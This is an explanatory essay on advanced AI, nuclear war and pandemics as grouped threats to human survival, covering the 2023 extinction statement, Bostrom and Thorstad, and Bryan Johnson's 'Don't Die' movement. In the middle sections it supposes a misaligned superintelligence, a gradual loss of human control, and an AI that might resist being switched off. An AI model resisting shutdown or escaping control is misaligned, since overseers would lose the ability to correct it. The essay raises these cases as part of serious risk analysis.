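# AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics as joint threats to human survival

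## The three dangers and how they came to be named together

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and officials have often named advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and pandemics together as dangers that could end civilisation or kill everyone. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Apart from a short preamble, it is a single sentence in which the signatories ask the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

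More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed the statement by the day it came out, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of three frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable AI models): Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did the research chief of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. Some signatories had worked on the other dangers, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on the effects of nuclear war. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the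 Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat from AI looks like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center demanded nothing so specific. It wanted to create "common knowledge", so that each expert who worried about extinction would learn that others did too, and that the others knew it.

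The sentence is so short that people can read it in more than one way. "Alongside" places AI in the same class of priority as the other two dangers, without implying that the three are equally probable or giving a probability for any of them. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, so a person can sign while believing that neither a pandemic nor a nuclear war could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety went further in the headline of its press release, which put the extinction risk from AI "on scale with nuclear war". At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, took the weaker reading. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI threatens human extinction at all. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI is a risk of about the same order as pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic.

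### How the list grew

Novelists imagined each of the three dangers separately, long before anyone listed them together. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a worldwide plague causes most of the deaths; Samuel Butler's 1863 essay on self-improving machines; and H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, which features atomic weapons.

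Scientists' warnings about human survival began with nuclear weapons alone. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, a warning about war with hydrogen bombs. It counted the loss of London, New York and Moscow among the "minor disasters" of such a war, because the world might recover from it in a few centuries. The signatories worried more about fallout. A hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll had spread radioactive dust over a far wider area than anyone had expected and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A war with many such bombs might therefore kill everybody, a few at once and most of them slowly. The manifesto did not claim that it would, only that the best-informed experts thought it possible.

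Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, added three technologies to the list of dangers in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired*. They were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, by which he meant robots at least as intelligent as people. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals. He also thought they posed a worse kind of danger because they can copy themselves, so one robot or microbe can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Pandemics joined the list with this essay, as the fear that somebody would deliberately create a plague.

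In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted disasters by how they end, whatever technology causes them. He listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability, and offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth (a superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work), an engineered pathogen fifth, and natural disease ninth. All three dangers of the 2023 statement were therefore on one list by 2002. The fear of AI had also changed. Joy, following the roboticist Hans Moravec, had pictured robots that out-compete people for land and energy, as one species displaces another,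 whereas Bostrom pictured a machine with the wrong goal.

Martin Rees, a British astronomer, brought the subject to a wide readership in *Our Final Century* (2003). The subtitle of the American edition lists terror, error and environmental disaster. Error matters for pandemics because well-meaning researchers could start one through a laboratory accident. Beard and Bronson quote his observation that the worst disasters were natural for most of history but man-made in the twentieth century. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* in March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. He judged natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes to be far smaller than man-made ones. Of the dangers he named, he thought AI was the most likely to ruin humanity's future in the coming century, followed by engineered pandemics.

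By then nanotechnology was no longer counted among the main dangers. No single argument seems to have removed it, and the simplest explanation is that the feared machines were never built. Joy had dropped the idea when physicists persuaded him that it might not work, then took it up again in 1999 after a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He judged that the key breakthrough, a machine that assembles things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but none had been built by 2020.

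In 2023, people noticed that the sentence left out climate change. The Center for AI Safety gave no reason in the preamble or the press release, and the words "such as" leave the list open. Commenters on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the forum post that announced the sentence, made their own guesses. One thought AI was closer to nuclear weapons and biology because fewer actors are involved and the disaster would be more abrupt. Another expected that in the United States both political camps would criticize a comparison with climate. A third regretted the omission because, in their view, climate is the one major risk the world is handling well, so giving AI the same attention as pandemics and nuclear war is not very reassuring. The omission also fits an older pattern. Bostrom put runaway warming last of his eleven causes of extinction and classed moderate warming as something humanity could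 endure. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben still signed the sentence.

### How each could kill on a global scale

In a nuclear war, blast and fire would kill first, in and around the attacked cities, and fallout would then kill people downwind. Since the 1980s, researchers have given more attention to a slower process, nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, above the level where rain could wash it out. The soot would block sunlight, temperatures would drop, and harvests would fail even in countries that were not bombed. If that is right, hunger could cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that the climatic effects were not well known, and scientists still dispute their size.

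A pandemic grows because each infected person can infect others, and air travel and crowded cities speed its spread. Natural diseases have killed enormous numbers of people without endangering the species. Bostrom counts the Black Death and smallpox among disasters that did not determine humanity's long-term fate. The worry about an engineered pandemic, one caused by a deliberately modified pathogen, is that someone could create a disease more dangerous than any natural one, perhaps without meaning harm. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who tried to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced one that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

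AI is harder to picture as a danger because it has no blast or infection of its own. It would have to cause a disaster through something else, such as weapons, pathogens, power grids, or people who follow its instructions. One route is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), gives the example of new pathogens, designed with the help of AI, to which humans have no effective defence. In that case, AI would make the danger of pandemics worse.

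The other route is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. This would not require malice, but Bostrom specified that the system's intellectual advantage must actually give it the power to do such a thing. Much of the later argument about AI concerns that condition.

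People could also lose control gradually. Joy quotes a passage about a society that hands more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually people don't understand the systems well enough to run things without them and don't dare to turn them off. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where the reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

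### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Much disagreement about the three dangers comes from people using the same words for different outcomes. Four terms need separating:

- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- Civilisational collapse is the loss of organised society worldwide, with survivors who may or may not rebuild.
- A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies often set the line at 10% within five years, which today would mean some 800 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War.
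- Existential risk, Bostrom's term, is the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

A global catastrophe can be much less severe than the other three, and the survivors might keep their governments, universities and power stations. An existential catastrophe need not kill many people. Bostrom includes a repressive world government that lasts permanently. Collapse is harder to classify because it would count as existential only if the survivors never recovered, though even a collapse that lasted some centuries would be horrific. Bostrom thought that humanity might survive an all-out nuclear war, but he was not certain that survivors would rebuild an industrial civilisation, since earlier generations have used up much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore. Surviving books and records would make rebuilding easier.

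Suppose two people agree that a large nuclear war is more likely than an AI disaster, and that the war would leave survivors. One wants to prevent as many deaths as possible in the coming decades and puts nuclear war first. The other cares most about whether anyone survives and puts AI first. They could argue for a long time about which danger is "bigger", even though they may not disagree about any facts.

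### The grouping in 2026

The most familiar public gauge of these dangers is the Doomsday Clock. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew a clock face close to midnight for the magazine's cover. As Beard and Bronson recount, the editor moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to three after the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949. They stood at two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded thermonuclear weapons, and at seventeen in 1991, the furthest ever from midnight. A board of experts now sets the time once a year, based on a judgement that cannot be converted into a probability.

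For decades the Doomsday Clock was about nuclear weapons, and Bill Joy still described it that way in 2000. By 2020 the *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, estimated that the magazine gave about 40% of its attention to nuclear weapons and 40% to climate change, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. AI was among the "disruptive technologies" that multiply those two threats.

On 27 January 2026 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock forward four seconds, to 85 seconds before midnight. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) reported that this was the closest ever. The Bulletin named the three dangers of 2023 (nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology and AI) along with climate change. The board wrote about AI chiefly as a hazard in military systems, an aid to designing pathogens and a source of disinformation,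 and did not mention in its main statement that AI might escape human control.

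## The case for treating the three as one problem

People who group the three dangers mostly do so because they think the dangers arise in the same way and defeat the same ordinary safeguards. The usual argument has five premises:

1. In any given century, nature is very unlikely to kill everyone.
2. A few human technologies are more dangerous than nature in this respect.
3. People may invent more of them.
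4. Trial and error, the ordinary way of making a technology safe, fails when the first serious error may be the last.
5. Safety from such disasters benefits every country whether or not it pays, so each country pays for too little of it.

If all five premises are true, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI are one class of problem, and it makes sense to ask how humanity should handle the whole class. The evidence is much better for the first premise than for the next two.

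### The risk from nature

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, because it has never happened. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated limits on the natural rate from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant yearly chance μ of killing everyone, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so they rule out higher rates with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000 it would have one chance in ten, so they think the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000.

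Survivorship bias could spoil this method. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can do the calculation, so a long record might show luck instead of safety. To model the bias, the paper adds a step that has to happen before extinction, the arrival of scientific observers. If extinction rates were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and their records would be shorter than ours. In the version of the model where the step has a constant chance of happening at any time, the bias raises the strictest bound by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the looser ones by a factor of less than two.

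The bias becomes severe only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools some 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before both were widespread in Europe and western Asia. The fossil record of other mammals also fits the bound.

The bound covers only extinction, so a global catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population would not count against it. It also covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Natural pandemics are a borderline case, because air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally. According to the paper, anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least fourteenfold. The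 case for listing pandemics among the causes of extinction therefore depends mostly on engineered ones.

### The risk from technology

Human-made dangers have no comparable record, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that comparing them with natural ones relies far more on speculation. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through nuclear winter, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the strictest bound on natural risk.

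Both inputs are weak. Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, and the one in a thousand is an assumption. The result also depends on picking the worst year. If the other years since 1945 are assumed to carry no risk, the average over all eighty is about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the 1 in 87,000 bound but still above the 1 in 870,000 one. Extinction is also hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The premise is much easier to defend for collapse or global catastrophe than for extinction, but the natural bound can't then be used as the comparison.

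The case for expecting further dangers comes largely from Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it is drawn.

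Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Atomic bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in 1933 that a bomb could be made from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. A ban on the materials would have been nearly impossible to enforce. Among billions of people, some would have wanted to destroy a city out of hatred, for money or because of mental illness, and any one of them could have done it.

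The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

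- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough. An engineered pathogen could fit this type.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. The Cold War would have been closer to this if neither side had been able to protect its missiles from a surprise attack.
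- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter): a technology has a hidden flaw, so that even well-coordinated people go ahead with it and destroy civilisation by accident.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He notes that people have long warned that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking, but says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He also worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy. His complaint about the evidence is fair, though a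 trend line would not help much with a discovery that changes the situation in one step.

### Why the usual safeguards fail

Engineers often make a technology safe by studying its failures, but they cannot do this if a failure kills everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues could not safely test this, so they relied on a calculation, which showed that it would not happen. The first atomic test, in July 1945, proved them right. Nine years later American scientists miscalculated the power of the Castle Bravo bomb, the Bikini test whose fallout alarmed Russell and Einstein. They expected 6 megatons and no more than 8, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in this calculation rather than the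 one about the atmosphere.

This premise is strongest for disasters that have no smaller versions. Ordinary epidemics and false alarms at missile bases do teach people something about worse disasters. But learning may not be enough. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet, as Bostrom points out, they agreed only to limited disarmament.

Economists have a partial explanation, which is that protection from a worldwide disaster is a global public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A country with 5% of the world's people that reduced such a risk at its own expense would bear the entire cost and receive a twentieth of the benefit. If it counted only its own citizens, it would reject a measure whose worldwide benefit was nineteen times its cost. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, gave this as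 a reason to expect nations to underinvest in preventing existential disasters. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, made the same point about AI and bioterrorism in a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published, and added that much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot pay.

Disease surveillance fits this account well, because a country that detects an outbreak early protects everyone else. Nuclear weapons fit it less well. Governments spend too little on nuclear safety, but they also endanger the world as a by-product of buying weapons they believe make them safer.

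### What several small risks add up to

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three dangers has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.999³ for one year and 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, for a century, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one disaster in the century. Removing one danger completely would lower that chance to about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

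So a world that completely solved one of the three problems would still have more than two thirds of its original risk. That is a good reason to pay attention to all three, but a weaker reason to treat them as a single project. Removing the first danger lowers the total risk by 7.8 percentage points, the second by a further 8.6 and the last by 9.5. Each success makes the next more valuable, because people saved from one disaster are less likely to die in another once other dangers are gone, but with risks this small the effect is modest. Three teams working without any contact could achieve nearly as much as one joint team.

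The three dangers are probably not independent, since a war between great powers could lead governments to use nuclear weapons, release pathogens and deploy AI recklessly. In the extreme case where all three always occur in the same year, the chance of disaster in a century falls to 9.5%. Removing one danger would then not reduce the risk, because the other two would still occur, but removing their common cause would eliminate it. For the same individual risks, correlation therefore lowers the total risk and strengthens the case for working on common causes.

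Whether the risks fall over time matters even more. If they stay constant, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 45% after two centuries and 95% after a thousand years. If all three instead halve every twenty years, the chance is about 8% over the first century and hardly grows after that. In this example, steadily reducing all three risks does more good than eliminating one.

### Bess's planet-level dangers

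Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, thinks the dangers have a common cause in the competition between sovereign states. Each government fears that a rival will get a powerful technology first, so it acts less cautiously and less openly. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) adds climate change as a fourth danger. He describes fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI as extremely powerful, capable of great benefit as well as harm, and hard to control. Engineers struggle to guarantee that they work as intended, and societies struggle to govern the political, economic and military processes that put them to use.

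Bess calls these "planet-level dangers" and argues that only planet-level solutions can deal with them. He proposes small steps towards a democratic federation built on the United Nations, with 2150 as a speculative completion date. National governments would still do most of the governing, and the UN would coordinate matters such as military security, climate and dangerous technologies. He compares small reforms to compound interest. In 1950 western Europe had just come out of a war that followed centuries of others, and four decades later its governments were signing the treaty that created the European Union. He also thinks that partial cooperation would bring some of the benefits, even if nobody finishes the plan.

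Bess's list shows that it is unclear which threats the argument should cover. He excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are rare and people may not be able to stop them, but climate change meets his criteria. He also says all four technologies share a potential for uncontrolled exponential growth. That describes a nuclear chain reaction or a spreading microbe quite well. He concedes that fossil fuels don't work exponentially and points to the growth in their use, but the use of many harmless inventions has grown in the same way. In 2022 he wrote that AI posed no existential danger yet and that the serious problem was three to five decades away, a timetable that now looks slow.

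### Thorstad's objections

Many people who argue for grouping the dangers also claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value because humanity's future could be so long. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt, argues in *High risk, low reward* that this claim conflicts with the belief that risk is high.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. If somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is fv. This does not depend on r, so even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century of human life. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity,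 but it shortens the expected future that the action saves by the same proportion.

Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth less than five present centuries. If an action instead removes a tenth of the risk in every future century, it is worth five ninths of a present century. Reducing risk can still have astronomical value in a "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which risk is high now but soon drops to a very low level and stays there. The table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century, in units of the value of one century.

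| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares two patients. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but will probably live a long life if she survives. The other faces the same daily risk for a year. It is worth spending a great deal to get the first patient through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

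Defenders have given several reasons to expect a safe period. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would happen quickly, or why it would reduce the risk so much. The economic theorist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. Anyone who accepts the five premises will find that hard to accept, since the last premise implies that societies will spend too little. Others, including Sagan, hope that settlements in space will bring safety. These would help against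 asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that in the short term they would stop an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence.

He leaves open the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. He says this question is too large for his paper, but the omission is serious for this report because AI is one of the three dangers it covers.

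Another defence is that nobody knows the long-run risk well enough to assume it stays high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting a billion years either very high or very low. The post also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggested that a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the figure it associates with the economist Nicholas Stern, was at least ten times too high. Averaging expected survival times across such disagreements favours the optimist. At 0.1% a year humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800. This defence weakens Thorstad's conclusion by casting doubt on the premise that risk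 is high in every century, so defenders who use it have to give up some of their pessimism about the future.

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that three common mistakes have inflated published estimates of how much good risk reduction does, and that correcting them could lower its value enough to threaten the moral case for it. Thorstad is disputing estimates of value, not of how likely a disaster is. *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, explains that leading models leave out parameters that matter.

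If each of the three dangers has a 0.1% chance a year of ending humanity, the expected wait for the end is about 330 years. Permanently removing one danger would extend the wait to only 500 years, though someone who ignored the other two might conclude that it would save the entire future. Removing a second would extend the wait to 1,000 years. Removing all three would leave only natural risks, and at the 1 in 87,000 bound the wait would be at least 87,000 years. Almost all of the gain comes from removing the last danger, so anyone who cares chiefly about the distant future has a stronger reason to treat the dangers together than the century-long figures suggested.

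There is still a case for reducing these risks if we count only people alive today. Cutting a 20% extinction risk by a tenth lowers the chance of everyone dying by two percentage points, which saves an expected 160 million of the eight billion people now alive. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost on these grounds, and his models give little reason to reject those measures.

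### Shared structure, separate remedies

The argument reasonably supports the claim that the dangers have a common structure: people create them, they may allow no second attempt, and each state has too little reason to prevent them. But it doesn't show that they are equally large. If the illustration instead gave one danger a 1% chance of striking each year and left the other two at 0.1%, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be about 70%. Removing one of the smaller dangers would reduce it to 67%, while removing the largest would reduce it to 18%. Somebody who believed these figures could accept all five premises and still spend nearly all their effort on the largest danger.

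A common structure also does not imply a common remedy. Bostrom thinks that Type 1 vulnerabilities require policing so effective that no small group can carry out an attack, and he imagines every citizen wearing cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. Type 2a vulnerabilities, where states themselves are the problem, require an authority able to restrain states, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could easily make matters worse. In principle a single dominant superpower could be that authority, but this would be very different from Bess's democratic federation. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could entrench a despotic regime and that a world government could fall into the wrong hands, but he does not say whether the protection would be worth these risks.

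Bess draws a similar distinction. Nuclear weapons give off radiation that helps inspectors find them, whereas he expects synthetic biology and advanced AI to be far easier to make and hide. His near-term proposals therefore differ: treaties to restrict destabilising weapons, better preparation for pandemics, government oversight of synthetic biology, and research on AI safety. The only proposal common to all three threats is a long-term institution to oversee them.

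## “Don't kill each other”: survival as the goal everyone shares

Bess's federation and Bostrom's universal surveillance would require rival governments to agree on a great deal. A more modest idea starts from a wish they may already share, not to be killed. "Don't kill each other" is probably a very old principle, but its best-documented use for the age of AI comes from Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who sold his payments company, Braintree, in 2013 and later became famous for spending about $2 million a year to slow his own ageing.

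### Johnson's four principles

At a conference in July 2023, Johnson gave four rules, which Payton (2023) reported in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and don't underestimate aligning with AI. He said nothing else was on humanity's to-do list. The wording of the fourth rule varies. In Longevity Investors' undated interview *Bryan Johnson in pursuit of a singular goal*, it is "align with AI", which could mean that people should adapt to AI. He was clearer on a cryptocurrency podcast, Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025), where he said people should align AI with "don't die".

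His argument begins with how little people can know about the future. He told the journalist Mike Solana, in *DON'T DIE*, that superintelligence leaves people facing "a wall of fog", unable to predict or plan for what lies behind it. On the podcast he compared us to *Homo erectus*, who would have predicted better foraging and more war but could not have imagined atoms, radio or antibiotics. He held the same view in October 2026, saying in Mills (2026), *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, that no human knows enough to tell whether we are heading for utopia, dystopia or extinction.

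Johnson thinks that, despite this ignorance, we can be sure nobody wants to die right now. People look both ways before crossing the street, wear seatbelts and throw out mouldy food. He calls survival the only aim that everyone shares and concludes that a species building superintelligence should rank existence above profit, status and power. He also argues that if people want AI to value existence, they should set an example by not killing themselves and each other while they build it. He told Bankless that AI is the whole reason for his project.

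In *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io, Johnson says he began the project thinking about climate risk, AI risk and a species "at each other's throats with nukes and biowarfare". That list includes nuclear weapons and deliberate pandemics, but not natural ones. In a March 2025 post on X, reported by NDTV, he announced that he was building a religion and warned of extinction unless people found a "unifying framework to solve human alignment and AI alignment".

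Almost nobody wants to die right now. But survival may not be the only goal people share, since hardly anyone wants to be in pain or lose their children either. And a wish can be universal without being the strongest one people have. Johnson's own examples support this. He describes cryptocurrency traders who ruin their health by waking every couple of hours to check prices, and he remarks that a person can smoke a cigarette while looking both ways to cross the street. The wish everyone shares seems to be to survive the next few minutes. Nuclear war and AI carry some chance of death in a future year, and people take risks like that all the time.

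Johnson also does not explain in these interviews how an AI would learn the aim from the example humans set, or whose death it should try to prevent. He says that the only enemy of a superintelligent being is entropy, the tendency of everything to run down, and that such a being would try not to die. An AI that applied this to itself might resist being switched off.

### Johnson's critics

Many critics find the project selfish. Reality Studies' *Don't Die* describes it as the ideology of endless growth applied to one man's body, and predicts that life extension would let the richest people hoard even more of a finite planet. The article proposes a collective version that would refuse to accept the extinction of humanity and the ecosystems it depends on. One of the Bankless hosts was happy for humanity not to die, but thought there was something greedy about one person seeking that for himself.

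Johnson answers that nobody can do this alone and calls it a team sport. He told Fortune (2024) that it does not matter whether he dies, only whether the species makes not dying its one concern. That seems a fair answer on the principle, because his third rule is much the same as what *Reality Studies* calls for. The rest of the complaint is about how a rich man spends his money, and someone could think he spends it badly but still agree that rivals share an interest in survival.

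Other critics defend mortality. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *What could Bryan Johnson teach us about dying?*, draws on Martin Heidegger's view that our lives improve when we stop treating death as a problem to solve. But a person can accept their own death at ninety and still object to a nuclear war. Lincoln Cannon's *Don't die can be good but thriving is always better* (2025) is a bigger problem for Johnson, because Cannon agrees with him about the stakes and still insists that some things are worse than death. If governments believe that too, they may risk annihilation rather than accept defeat.

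The religious language has also put people off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was appalled that *MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Johnson, and wrote in *Technology Review jumps the shark* that nobody needs a new religion to counter the worship of AI because ordinary atheism is enough. Johnson has kept using such language. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, he told the *Telegraph* in October 2026 that he stands in the same line as Jesus, Buddha and Muhammad.

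As a religion, "Don't Die" has to win converts, even though its main attraction is that everybody already accepts it. Johnson hosts dinners to spread the idea, has written a 35-page guide for other hosts and hopes for a million such dinners. He told Lifespan.io that he had never got anyone to understand it without a two-hour conversation, and the interviewer could not entirely follow it even after one.

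The same interviewer asked whether exercise, diet and sleep were an anticlimactic answer to dangers on this scale. Johnson replied that most people feel powerless over AI and climate, and that looking after their own bodies changes how they see everything else, from school meals to politics. He offered his own experience as evidence. Vinokour was less hopeful in *How I Didn't Die* (2025), concluding at Johnson's New York summit that optimising oneself like an AI is futile and very expensive. Even if Johnson is right about habits, a handful of leaders make the decisions in a missile crisis, so healthier citizens would help only if they changed what those leaders do.

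### What enemies have in common

Others besides Johnson have made the case for a common interest in survival. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had already asked people in 1955 to think as members of a species whose existence was in doubt. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made the idea more exact by arguing that enemies almost never have completely opposed interests. A war of extermination would be an exception, but in most wars there are outcomes that both sides want to avoid. Schelling and Morton Halperin later described arms control as a kind of military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for.

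Schelling also explained why a common interest may not be enough. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who has one too. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. Each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing, which makes the fear more reasonable.

Johnson tends to skip this problem. He told Longevity Investors that war and killing are silly when people are so close to a breakthrough in intelligence. In a talk for the investment firm ARK Invest, quoted by CEOInterviews in *Bryan Johnson on new ideology*, he said that our only enemy is entropy, not each other or nation states. Sharing that belief would not necessarily stop the householder and the burglar from shooting.

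### When restraint pays

A simple game shows how a shared wish to survive can affect a rivalry. Two sides, such as states or laboratories, each decide whether to hold back or race ahead with a dangerous technology. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the side that is choosing.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

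A side that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also races. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 4 by holding back.

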